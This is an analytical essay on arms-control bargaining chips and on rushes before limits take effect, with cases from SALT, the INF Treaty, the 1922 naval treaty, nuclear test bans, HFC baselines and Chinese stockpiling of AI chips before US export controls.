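The two governments also disagreed about what the Vladivostok outline covered. It counted bomber-carried missiles with a range over 600 km. Soviet officials said this included cruise missiles, while the Americans said it covered only ballistic ones. Huisken finds the Soviet reading justified, because the two sides had discussed cruise missiles at the summit and the United States was not developing a long-range ballistic missile for bombers.

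In January 1976 Kissinger went to Moscow with a Pentagon-backed offer to limit cruise missiles on surface ships and bombers if the Soviet Union would count its new Backfire bomber under the treaty. While he was there, Ford asked Admiral James Holloway how many cruise missiles the Navy could put on each ship. The Navy didn't much want them on surface ships, and Holloway said it had no programme to put any there. He said the Pentagon had included them in the limits partly to "help kill" the idea. "I am dumbfounded by what you are saying today," Ford replied.

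Kissinger appears to have reached a provisional deal in Moscow. It would have let bombers carry cruise missiles with a range of up to 2,500 km, counted each such bomber as a missile with MIRVs, and banned long-range cruise missiles on ships and submarines. The Defense Department and others in Washington objected, and a presidential election was coming. The talks stalled for the rest of the year.

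President Jimmy Carter then made the missile harder to trade by cancelling the B-1 bomber in 1977, because older bombers would now have to rely on cruise missiles. For the same reason, the cancellation didn't reassure Soviet officials. The B-1 had been a bargaining chip as well, and Carter's harshest critics complained that he had dropped it without getting anything from Moscow. Ronald Reagan revived the bomber a few years later.

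The 1979 treaty put only loose limits on the cruise missile. Each side could arm 120 aircraft with long-range cruise missiles without giving up any MIRVed missiles. An existing bomber could carry up to 20, and the average per aircraft across all types could not exceed 28. A temporary protocol banned the deployment of ground- and sea-launched versions with a range over 600 km until the end of 1981, but allowed testing. The United States planned to build 3,400 of the air-launched version between 1980 and 1986.

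The cruise missile did win a concession. The United States badly wanted to stop the Soviet Union from putting more warheads on each of its large missiles. Soviet negotiators had said they would agree only if every 20 cruise missiles on aircraft counted as one MIRVed missile. The Americans got the warhead limit with a looser rule, based on an average of 28 cruise missiles per aircraft.

This was a modest gain from a weapon that repeatedly halted the talks. During the delays the Soviet Union deployed more missiles with MIRVs, along with the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit all of Western Europe. It also developed its own long-range cruise missile. American officials revealed tests of this missile in February 1979, and Huisken thinks the Soviet Union probably decided to build it in 1975 or 1976. If the American cruise missile programme was originally meant to control Soviet cruise missiles,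 it probably had the opposite effect. The United States kept its cruise missile and accepted a few limits on it.

### The MX missile

The MX was a large new land-based missile, intended partly to answer the heavier Soviet ones. In March 1977, the Carter administration offered to give it up if Moscow gave up the SS-16, a mobile missile. The offer was part of a package of deep cuts, which the Soviets angrily rejected.

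Fourteen months later the Soviet side proposed banning all new land-based intercontinental missiles until the end of 1985. This would have stopped the MX, and the Americans turned it down. Carter's officials judged that the Senate would probably reject a treaty that ruled out the missile. They also thought the ban would favour the Soviet Union, which had several active production lines and could more easily improve its existing missiles. Towards the end of 1978, when the MX had become more useful for bargaining with the Senate than with Moscow, Carter proposed funding its full-scale development, apparently in part to win over senators who disliked SALT.

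Reagan used the older argument when support for the MX missile weakened again in Congress. The Air Force had not found an affordable way to base the MX where a Soviet first strike could not destroy it. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft recommended putting it in vulnerable silos anyway, partly because the missile could help win cuts in heavy Soviet missiles. Reagan defended the MX in the *Washington Post* that May as "A Key to Arms Reduction". Woolf finds no evidence that his administration ever planned to cancel it, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 did not restrain it.

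The MX finally became part of a trade in START II, which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993. The treaty would have eliminated the MX together with Russia's heavy SS-18 missiles. By then the Pentagon had largely lost interest in the MX, so giving it up was a small concession. START II never took effect, and the United States retired its last MX missiles in 2005 anyway, without getting the Russian cuts.

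### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In its dual-track decision of December 1979, NATO agreed to deploy new American missiles in Europe while negotiating limits on missiles of the same range. The new weapons were the Pershing II, a ballistic missile, and a ground-launched cruise missile descended from the one Laird had started in 1972. They were a response to the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and probably had about 140 launchers operational by the end of 1979.

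Carter's administration wanted equal limits, while the Soviet Union proposed freezing the number of such weapons in Europe. A freeze would have let the Soviet Union keep its SS-20s but made NATO cancel missiles it had not yet deployed. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union eliminated the SS-20 and two older types. Soviet negotiators countered with gradual cuts that would also have covered some American aircraft. When the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out.

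Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In October 1986 he was willing to remove the missiles from Europe but keep some in Asia, and by June 1987 he had accepted a worldwide ban. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 km and allowed inspectors to visit bases and factories. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846.

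The strategy's supporters have good reason to cite this case. John Maurer, who wants the United States to build up before it negotiates, wrote in 2019 that the deployment "compelled the Soviet Union to enter the INF Treaty". Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated a later treaty with Russia, argues more narrowly that Soviet leaders changed their minds when they realised the missiles could hit command posts in Moscow without warning.

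Woolf's main objection is that the Soviets first responded to the deployment by leaving the talks. The missiles had been in place for more than a year when they returned, and by then they had a leader who wanted to reform the Soviet Union and reduce the burden of military spending. Woolf concludes that the missiles alone were unlikely to have produced a treaty, and that the change of leadership mattered at least as much.

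This shows that NATO's missiles weren't enough on their own, though they may still have been necessary. Gorbachev gave up weapons that the Soviet Union had already paid for in exchange for the removal of weapons that threatened Moscow. He might have scrapped some SS-20s to save money even if NATO had deployed nothing, but he would have had much less reason to accept a complete ban, allow more inspectors and destroy more missiles than the United States did. The missiles probably improved the terms for the West once a Soviet leader wanted a deal.

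NATO had also been willing to trade the missiles from the beginning. It announced the talks together with the deployment, and from 1981 Reagan publicly stated what he wanted in return for cancelling it. In SALT II, by contrast, the Americans never settled on what they wanted in return for the cruise missile. NATO's offer was not entirely clear, since its governments said in 1979 that they needed some modernisation even if Moscow limited the SS-20, and few people expected a total ban. But when Gorbachev met Reagan's terms, the United States gave up all the missiles.

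### Did the weapons produce the treaties?

Supporters of bargaining chips argue that a rival will not make concessions to limit something the United States is not going to build. Maurer urges Congress to "forget restraint and double down on superiority" if it wants arms control with Russia and China. Marshall Billingslea, Donald Trump's arms control envoy, similarly warned in May 2020 that cutting nuclear modernisation during negotiations would hand the initiative to Moscow or Beijing, and said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Trump's first term ended without the three-way agreement that Billingslea wanted.

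Nitze, who represented the Defense Department in SALT I, feared that Congress would stop paying for Safeguard as soon as the two sides reached a partial agreement, leaving the Soviet Union with no reason to make further cuts. He wanted to negotiate limits and reductions together, while the United States still had something to offer. He was partly right. By the time Congress closed the last Safeguard site in 1976, the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-18, a heavy missile that could threaten the Minuteman silos. Nitze complained that Nixon had used the leverage too early and got too little for it.

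Other critics worried instead that governments do not use the leverage at all. The political scientists Robert Bresler and Robert Gray titled a 1977 article *Why Weapons Make Poor Bargaining Chips*, and Trident and the cruise missile fit that description. A weapon has to look as if it will enter service to worry the other side. The work that makes it look that way also gives it military users, foreign customers and defenders in Congress, who then object to a trade. The cruise missile soon had too many supporters for the government to give it up. Safeguard was not very convincing because it had too few committed supporters. Woolf makes a related point, that its advocates described it both as proof of a firm American commitment and as something the country was ready to trade away.

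Woolf's broader objection is to how advocates choose their evidence. They usually start with a successful treaty and look back for weapons spending that came before it. They nearly always find some, because the United States was modernising its nuclear forces for most of the Cold War. This method leaves out spending that produced no agreement, and it cannot show what would have happened without the weapons. It also assumes that a weaker rival will respond by negotiating, but the rival can also build more weapons, and the Soviet Union often did both.

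START is Woolf's clearest example of a buildup that did not speed up a treaty. American defence spending rose from $317 billion in 1981 to $426 billion in 1986, and the talks made no progress while it was rising. The Soviet side walked out of START as well in late 1983, after the missiles arrived in Europe. Serious progress began in 1986, when budgets had stopped growing. The two sides signed the treaty in July 1991, nine years after talks began. Woolf adds that the new American weapons slowed the last years of talks, because negotiators had to agree on how to count each one.

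Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A missile puts pressure on a rival when it is close to deployment, often years after Congress funds it, so the delay between funding and progress in the talks does not rule out a connection. SALT II also took more than six years, even without a buildup on Reagan's scale. But the record contradicts Maurer's claim that deploying Trident and the MX "hastened" START.

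A country can also lose its lead in a weapon before trading it for concessions. The United States had MIRVs years before the Soviet Union, and could have offered limits on them as one inducement in 1969. It deployed them instead. In May 1973 it proposed a freeze on land-based MIRVs that would have left it with hundreds of them and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRV that August. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, there was then no chance that Moscow would accept a freeze.

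Even a good bargain may not last if the other side accepted it out of weakness. Woolf agrees that the United States negotiated START II from a position of strength and won Russia's agreement to eliminate the SS-18 missile, which it had sought for 20 years. Russia could not afford to maintain the forces that START allowed. Its officials soon complained about the terms, and NATO's expansion, the 1999 war in Kosovo and American missile defence plans added to their resentment. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia abandoned START II, kept its SS-18s and started new programmes to get past American defences.

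## Did governments and firms rush before earlier freezes took effect?

Governments and companies have hurried to act before a limit applied, but the rush has usually been smaller than one would infer from the totals. A battleship takes about three years to build, so most of those a navy finishes just before a treaty were under way long before anyone expected the treaty. To judge how much of the activity a limit caused, one has to compare it with earlier plans as well as earlier years.

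### The battleship *Mutsu*, 1921

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new battleships that would strain their budgets. In July 1921 President Warren Harding called a conference on naval arms, which opened in Washington on 12 November. On the first day the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three navies stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap nearly all the unfinished ones. Governments therefore had about four months' notice, counting from Harding's call, but until Hughes spoke the other governments could only guess where he would draw the line between finished and unfinished ships.

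Hughes based each navy's limit on its existing strength, and the Americans counted part-built ships in proportion to how complete they were. Each country could keep one very new ship, which for Japan was the *Nagato*. Her sister ship, the *Mutsu*, was on the American list for scrapping. Japan had commissioned the *Mutsu* on 24 October 1921, 19 days before the conference opened. *The Naval Ratio*, a cable of 19 November held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported that Japanese newspapers were insisting she was in commission, not merely launched as Hughes had said.

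Japan would have had the *Mutsu* at about the same time without a conference, although the timing looks suspicious and she has a reputation as a ship hurried to completion to save her from the scrapyard. Japan laid her down in June 1918 and launched her in May 1920. In February 1921, five months before Harding's call, the British government expected Japan to finish her in the middle of that year, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1921). She entered service a few months later than that. The British forecast may have been too optimistic, and the Japanese navy could still have rushed the last weeks of work or commissioned her with some of it undone.

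Finishing the *Mutsu* helped Japan keep her. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the chief Japanese delegate, refused to give her up. Schoolchildren had donated money towards her, and a December 1921 press report in Papers Past described intense feeling about her throughout Japan. By 30 November the talks had reached deadlock. Hughes, Kato and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, then met privately at Hughes's home, where Hughes made clear that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the other two countries would have to build as well. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, this dispute led to all five of the battleships that the treaty added to Hughes's opening plan. They were the *Mutsu*, two American ships already under construction, and two British ships not yet started.

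The treaty that the powers signed on 6 February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), names every ship that each country could keep and has no reference date. To make room for the additions, Japan gave up the old battleship *Settsu*, the United States gave up two old ships and Britain gave up four. Once the exchanges were complete, the United States would have 525,850 tons of capital ships, Britain 558,950 and Japan 301,320. The ratio between the navies survived, but each ended up with a more modern fleet than Hughes had proposed.

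Even a nearly finished ship could be cancelled. The American battleship *Washington* was almost 76% complete when work stopped on 8 February 1922, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*. Hughes had first wanted to complete her, but chose the *West Virginia* instead because the government had spent more on that ship. The navy used the *Washington* for weapons tests and sank her as a target in 1924. The treaty did let each country save two ships from scrapping by converting them into aircraft carriers.

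Britain's buildup best fits the dates, though it existed mostly on paper. A few weeks before the conference, Britain formally ordered four huge capital ships, the G3 class. Navy General Board describes a consensus among historians that the government ordered them only as bargaining chips and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them. Britain then counted all four in the tonnage it was sacrificing. Balfour also tried to get two of the G3s built as compensation for the *Mutsu*, but Hughes held him to two smaller ships of 35,000 tons each.

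### Nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium

A ban on testing has no baseline, so a country that tests more beforehand gets no allowance afterwards. But it keeps what it has learned, which makes its reason to hurry closer to that of a firm stockpiling parts than to that of a country raising its count to get a higher limit.

By the mid-1950s, fear of radioactive fallout had created popular demand for a ban on nuclear tests. In early 1958 the Soviet Union finished a major series of tests and announced that it would stop if the United States did the same. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* describes what followed. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and reported that they could detect most tests. In August, President Dwight Eisenhower called for negotiations and announced a one-year moratorium, on condition that the Soviet Union also stopped. The talks opened on 31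 October, the cut-off date, so the laboratories had about ten weeks after Eisenhower's announcement to keep testing.

The yearly counts come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The American figure more than doubled in the last year, but only part of the increase was a response to the moratorium. The United States tested in the Pacific every second year, with six explosions in 1954 and 17 in 1956. The 1958 series, Hardtack I, had 35 and began in the spring, months before Eisenhower's announcement. Its planners may have suspected that it would be their last chance for a while, but a series of about that size was also predictable from the previous two.

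Hardtack II is much better evidence of a rush. It consisted of 37 tests in Nevada over roughly seven weeks, ending on 30 October. The main Nevada series of the year before had 29 tests and lasted more than four months. The *List of United States nuclear weapons tests*, a reference table, describes Hardtack II as an attempt to fit in all possible testing before the ban. The explosions were small, releasing 46 kilotons in total (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT), compared with more than 35,000 for Hardtack I. Officials had also planned a series called Operation Millrace before they turned it into Hardtack II, so some of the 37 tests would have happened anyway, but later and more slowly.

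The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in the autumn of 1958 and continued until 3 November, a few days after the talks opened. It conducted about twice as many tests that year as in 1957, though many of them were in an early series, before it offered to stop. Britain carried out slightly fewer tests than in 1957.

None of the three countries tested in 1959 or 1960. The Soviet Union surprised the American government by resuming on 1 September 1961, and held 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days. Together they were more powerful than all earlier tests combined. The United States tested 96 times in 1962, more than in any other year. Laboratories had kept designing new weapons during the moratorium, so both sides had a backlog to test when it ended.

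The next ban produced no rush. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced talks in Moscow on a test ban and said that the United States would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as others did the same. Kennedy's envoy had instructions to seek a ban on all tests, but the negotiators could not agree on one and settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They finished the text in ten days in July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in early August. The Soviet Union held no tests that year. The American laboratories held 47, but the treaty still allowed underground testing, so they had little to lose from it.

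### Bigger tests before the 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. President Richard Nixon, who was about to be forced from office by the Watergate scandal, wanted a quick agreement for a summit in Moscow, and a high threshold avoided the old arguments about inspections. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so both countries knew the limit and its start date almost 21 months in advance.

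The number of tests hardly changed, so the totals show no buildup. The United States held 24 in 1973, 22 in 1974, 22 in 1975 and 20 in 1976, while the Soviet Union held 17, 21, 19 and 21.

The size of the tests is more revealing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* (1990) mentions "a series of high-yield tests" in March 1976, the last month before the limit. The government had put every test between 200 and 1,000 kilotons into one category until that month, when it split the category in two. The United States conducted roughly a dozen tests with announced yields above 200 kilotons between the signing and the cut-off, more than half of them in the first three months of 1976. It had conducted about one in the 18 months before the signing.

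This looks like a response to the date. The laboratories kept the test site about as busy as before, but used it for explosions that would soon be illegal. Warheads designed for several hundred kilotons could not legally be tested at full power once the limit applied, so it made sense to test them first and leave the smaller ones until later. The treaty may have brought forward some large tests that would otherwise have happened in the late 1970s. The limit held well. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments promised to observe it in the meantime.

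### Soviet missile silos and SALT I

Under the freeze set by the Interim Agreement of May 1972, neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, long-range, land-based missiles) after 1 July 1972. The baseline favoured a side in the middle of a building programme, because launchers already under construction on that date counted as existing ones. A barely begun silo added as much to its owner's allowance as one with a missile inside.

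The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and was building none. American officials estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,618, including about 90 unfinished ones. The agreement likewise credited the Soviet Union with 740 missile launchers on submarines, counting boats still in the shipyards, and the United States with 656. The Soviet Union could go up to 950 and the United States to 710, but only by retiring older launchers.

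Choosing a start date for the announcement window is harder here than in the other cases. The two sides signed on 26 May, five weeks before the ban on new starts. But they had been negotiating since November 1969, and President Lyndon Johnson had proposed limits on missile defences in January 1967. That March, Premier Kosygin agreed in principle to talk about offensive weapons too. According to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, the two governments then agreed to start talks on 30 September 1968, but the United States called them off because the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia that August. Soviet planners could therefore have expected some kind of limit for five years before the signing.

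Western estimates put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at about 300 in 1966, 800 in 1968, 1,300 in 1970 and just over 1,500 in 1971. Most of this growth was probably not a response to the talks. It had begun before Johnson made his proposal, when the Soviet Union was far behind the United States and had good reason to catch up. It also slowed as the agreement approached, from around 250 launchers a year between 1968 and 1970 to fewer than 20 in the year before the signing.

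The unfinished silos are the best evidence for a deliberate rush. Soviet crews began most of them in early 1971, after a lull in new construction and while negotiators were discussing ceilings on offensive missiles. Starting them then would have made sense if Soviet leaders had foreseen that the final rule would count unfinished silos. But the negotiators had not yet agreed on such a rule, and the silos were of a new type that the Soviet Union seems to have needed for its next generation of missiles. They also made up only about 6% of Soviet ICBM launchers. There is no sign of a last-minute rush in the five weeks after the signing either. Western counts of Soviet ICBM launchers peaked at 1,618 in the mid-1970s, the same number that the Americans had estimated when they signed.

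The Soviet Union may instead have delayed the freeze rather than built faster to beat it. Kosygin had resisted limits on defences in 1967, and a government that was behind but catching up would have liked to put off serious talks until it had drawn level. This would still be a buildup before a freeze, since the limit would have come when it suited the builder. Launcher counts can't settle the question, because they would look much the same whether Moscow was stalling or was slow to see the value of an agreement.

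American critics of the agreement did not accuse Moscow of a last-minute rush. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) complained that the Soviet Union had used the agreement to legitimise a buildup "already initiated". The Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972 that the freeze would apply the brakes to Soviet missile deployment. The freeze did stop the number of silos from growing, but the Soviet Union could still improve the missiles in them. In 1974 it began replacing the SS-11 with the SS-19, which was more than 60% larger by volume, and three of its four new types of ICBM carried several warheads each.

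### Refrigerant gases and the Kigali Amendment

In October 2016, the countries that belong to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners and refrigerators. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

Rich countries accepted a baseline based mainly on 2011–2013, which was already over. China and most other developing countries got a baseline based mainly on their average output and consumption in 2020–2022, which was still more than three years away. They could also add 65% of an earlier limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the older gases that HFCs were replacing. Their production would freeze in 2024, then fall to 10% below the baseline in 2029, 30% below in 2035, 50% below in 2040 and 80% below in 2045.

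This gave producers an unusually clear reason to make more gas during the three baseline years. Because the baseline is an average of those years, one extra tonne in 2021 raised it by a third of a tonne. That third would raise the limit every year from 2024, by less as the cuts took effect. From 2024 to 2044, each extra tonne made in the baseline years adds about 5.5 tonnes of permitted output in total. A company that expected its own quota to follow its output could therefore sell gas at a loss for three years and hope to earn the money back later, when the limit had made the gas scarce.

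Chinese companies did much of what this arithmetic predicts. China is the world's largest producer of HFCs, and its manufacturers had been adding plants since before 2020. During the baseline years they kept output high even though they could not sell it all at a profit. R-32, the standard gas in new home air conditioners, sold at or below cost for much of the period. Producers told their shareholders that competition for quotas was the cause.

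Beijing had mixed interests, because a high national baseline would let its industry produce more HFCs for decades but would also mean more warming and a glut at home. At the end of 2021, with one baseline year left, the environment ministry banned new or larger plants for the main HFCs from the start of 2022. Companies could still run their existing plants hard.

As the companies had bet it would, the government then limited production for 2024 and divided the total between companies according to their average output in 2020–2022. The limit was 1.85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that weights each gas by how much it warms the planet. The price of R-32 roughly doubled in the first half of 2024, and the large producers' profits recovered strongly.

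The baseline probably accounts for a substantial part of the overproduction, though nobody can work out the exact share from the production figures. Demand for air conditioning was also growing, and chemical makers often build too many plants after a few good years even without a treaty. A glut alone could explain the low prices, but it doesn't explain very well why companies kept producing at a loss for so long instead of cutting output, as they ordinarily would, or why they themselves talked about quotas. India and several other hot countries negotiated a later baseline, 2024–2026, and Indian manufacturers have expanded their R-32 capacity during those years.

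### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

A 1990 American law limiting sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-fired power plants that causes acid rain, set off much less activity before the limit took effect than theory had predicted. President George H. W. Bush proposed the cap in the summer of 1989 and signed it into law on 15 November 1990. It applied to the 263 dirtiest generating units from January 1995 and to nearly all the others from 2000. Each unit received tradable allowances based on the fuel it had burned in 1985–1987, so a power company could not raise its allowance by burning more coal after the law was signed.

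Mine owners still had a reason to hurry. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that announcing a future limit on fossil fuels can increase pollution before the limit takes effect, which he called the green paradox. Owners who expect to sell less later try to sell more now, which lowers the price and encourages customers to burn more.

In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) used the Acid Rain Program for what they believe was the first test of this idea with real data. They examined coal deliveries to American power plants from 1986 to 1994 to see whether, after the announcement, coal became cheaper and plants burned more of it and shifted towards coal with more sulphur, whose owners had the most to lose.

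For the amount and type of coal, the study compared plants that the cap would cover from 1995 with other plants in the same states, most of which already had to meet federal limits on sulphur. If the announcement had caused a rush, purchases at the first group should have risen relative to the second after 1990. The two groups had moved together until then, which makes the comparison more convincing.

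Coal did become cheaper on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract. After adjustment for coal quality, transport costs and the price of natural gas, the average price in 1990–1992 was about 9% below that of 1987–1989. The discount on high-sulphur coal also widened by about 40%. The price evidence is the weakest part of the design because prices had no comparison group. Much of the fall also depends on high prices in 1988. Compared with 1989 alone, the fall is about half as large, though Bush had proposed the cap by the middle of that year, so prices may already have begun to respond.

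Lower prices did not lead the plants that the cap would cover to buy more coal overall, measured by heat content, than the comparison group. Purchases rose only among covered plants that got more than 40% of their coal on the spot market, by roughly 14–17% relative to other covered plants after the announcement. The rest were mostly tied to long contracts, averaging about ten years, so they had little chance to take advantage of temporarily low prices.

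After 1990 the covered plants' spot purchases of coal also contained less sulphur relative to those of the comparison group, the opposite of what Sinn's argument implies. In states where regulators had to approve each plant's plan for meeting the cap, companies seem to have reduced sulphur early as a precaution. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that the mechanism may have operated, but that market conditions and other regulations prevented it from raising emissions.

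### Where the rushes happened

The Acid Rain study is the only one of these cases with a comparison group, and it found the least evidence of a rush. The others rely on before-and-after counts and participants' accounts, and such counts make any growing activity look like a rush. For example, economists who knew only that American nuclear tests rose from 32 to 77 would have attributed the Pacific series to the moratorium too. People also tend to remember the suspicious cases. The *Mutsu* became famous because of her commissioning date, while few historians write about battleships that were finished on schedule and without dispute.

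In the convincing cases, the people who rushed already had what they needed. American laboratories had bomb designs and a working test site, and Chinese companies had plants with room to produce more, so they could respond in weeks or months. Japan could not have started and finished a battleship between Harding's call for a conference and its opening, and utilities could not easily escape ten-year coal contracts. When a project would take too long, governments looked for a quicker substitute that might still count, such as a British order for ships that the Treasury would never fund.

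Governments and firms also rushed to increase only what the limit would count or forbid. Before the 150-kiloton limit, the laboratories held larger tests but not more of them. Chinese producers gave up profit to raise their tonnage of gas, because tonnage determined the quotas. Anyone who looks for a buildup in the wrong quantity, such as the total number of tests, can therefore miss a large one.

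The rushes differed most in how long their effects lasted. The laboratories that brought tests forward to 1958 or 1976 gained knowledge a little sooner, but this did not loosen the limit that followed. Extra HFC output in 2020–2022 raised the limit, and China will keep a share of that increase even after the last cuts in 2045. The effect of completing the *Mutsu* fell between these two. It did not change the ratio between the navies, but it led to four more new battleships, two of which Britain would otherwise have had no right to build.

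## What did Chinese firms stockpile before export controls, and how much did it help?

American export controls stop companies from selling certain goods to certain buyers without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need one. For AI chips, the main test is processing power. Chips above a threshold need a licence to go to China, which officials can refuse. The controls also cover chips made outside the United States, because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. BIS has also restricted the machines and memory that China would need to make its own AI chips.

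Chinese buyers had very different amounts of notice before each control. In late August 2022 the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia and AMD letters limiting exports of certain chips, and a general rule followed on 7 October, according to the law firm WSGR's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The letters applied at once, so buyers had almost no chance to stockpile before they took effect. BIS tightened the rule in October 2023, added HBM in December 2024 and stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. The Trump administration then changed direction, announcing in December 2025 that China could buy the more powerful H200. A January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how officials review such licences. The newest restriction, from November 2026, covers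 chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Huawei's two-year supply

The stockpile that Huawei built up before September 2020 is perhaps the clearest example. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in May 2019. A year later it announced that foreign factories using American tools would need a licence to make chips that Huawei had designed, and gave them 120 days to finish orders already in production. Huawei therefore had 16 months of warning, and for the last four it knew the specific rule and the deadline.

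Huawei's annual report for 2019 shows inventories of 167 billion yuan (about $24 billion), 73% more than a year earlier. Sales were growing too, but inventories also rose relative to the cost of what Huawei sold, from under three months' worth to nearly four. That is an average over everything from phone cases to finished base stations. Nikkei reported in May 2020 that Huawei had built up as much as two years' supply of the most critical American chips.

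Huawei had four months' warning but still could not get all the chips it wanted from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best processors. According to press reports at the time, Huawei ordered 15 million units of the Kirin 9000, a new phone processor, and TSMC delivered about 8.8 million before the deadline.

Those chips lasted about two years, partly because Huawei was selling far fewer phones. It shipped about 240 million in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021, though some of that drop came from selling its budget brand, Honor. Counterpoint, a market research firm, found that no new phones were shipping with Huawei's own processors by the third quarter of 2022. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory. The stockpile covered roughly two of the three years between losing TSMC as a supplier and finding a replacement, and it supported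 only a small part of Huawei's earlier phone business.

### The orders that the October 2023 rule overtook

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed two slower chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell just inside the limits. Chinese companies expected Washington to ban these too. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with only $1 billion due to arrive that year and the rest in 2024.

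On 17 October BIS announced a rule covering both chips, to take effect 30 days later. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders early. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules* (Lim, 2023) cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that the 2024 orders exceeded $5 billion. On 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the rule applied to its chips immediately. This cut the time left for shipments from a month to about a week, and most of the $5 billion worth of chips probably never arrived.

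The $5 billion is therefore a poor measure of the stockpile. It reflects what Chinese companies wanted, and they probably would have wanted a good part of it without any threat of a ban. Nvidia's quarterly filings help separate stockpiling from ordinary demand. Its sales to China, including Hong Kong, rose from $2.7 billion in the quarter ending in July 2023 to $4.0 billion in the quarter ending in October. But Nvidia's sales were growing fast everywhere, and China's share rose only from 20% to 22%. If China's share had stayed level, its purchases would have been about $3.7 billion. On this rough comparison, the rush to buy before the ban added around $350 million that quarter. The filings count customers by billing address and include chips for video games, so the figure could easily be off by a few hundred million dollars either way. China's share fell to 9% in the next quarter.

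### The H20

Nvidia launched its next chip for China, the H20, in the first half of 2024. Analysts estimate that it shipped about a million H20s that year for roughly $12 billion (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings*), which suggests that normal purchases were about $1 billion a month.

The Information, citing unnamed people, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, nearly as much as Nvidia's $17 billion revenue from China in the whole previous financial year. Nikkei Asia, also citing unnamed people, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One of its sources put these rush orders at over $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth arrived before the ban. The totals need not conflict, because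 The Information's figure may include other buyers.

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 would need a licence. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, according to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Chinese companies therefore received at most 38% of the orders reported by Nikkei Asia, or 29% of those reported by The Information. The true shares are probably lower, since some of the $4.6 billion must have filled older orders. Nvidia, which had been preparing for the rush, wrote off $4.5 billion on H20 stock and purchase commitments.

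Nvidia's total sales in China were about $5.5 billion in that quarter, the same as in the quarter before, so the surge in orders did not show up in deliveries. But sales had more than doubled during 2024, from $2.5 billion in the quarter that ended in April, and China's share of Nvidia's sales rose from about 10% to 14% over the same period. Nikkei Asia's sources say the three companies started preparing for a ban in 2024, so some of the stockpiling may have happened then. However, the H20 was new, and sales of a new chip normally start low and climb, which could also explain the growth.

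#### Was it DeepSeek?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and very capable AI model, and Chinese firms hurried to offer it to their customers. In February Tencent began adding DeepSeek to WeChat, its very popular messaging app. Running a model for that many people takes a lot of chips. Nolan reports that Reuters' sources said that month that the boom in H20 orders was mainly due to DeepSeek, not fear of new rules.

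Nikkei Asia's sources gave a different account after the ban. "Every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance," a Chinese executive said, and an executive at a supplier described its clients as very calm because they had prepared. Neither group of sources was disinterested, since buyers and sellers have good reason to deny that they are racing a coming ban, and companies want their investors to think afterwards that they were ready.

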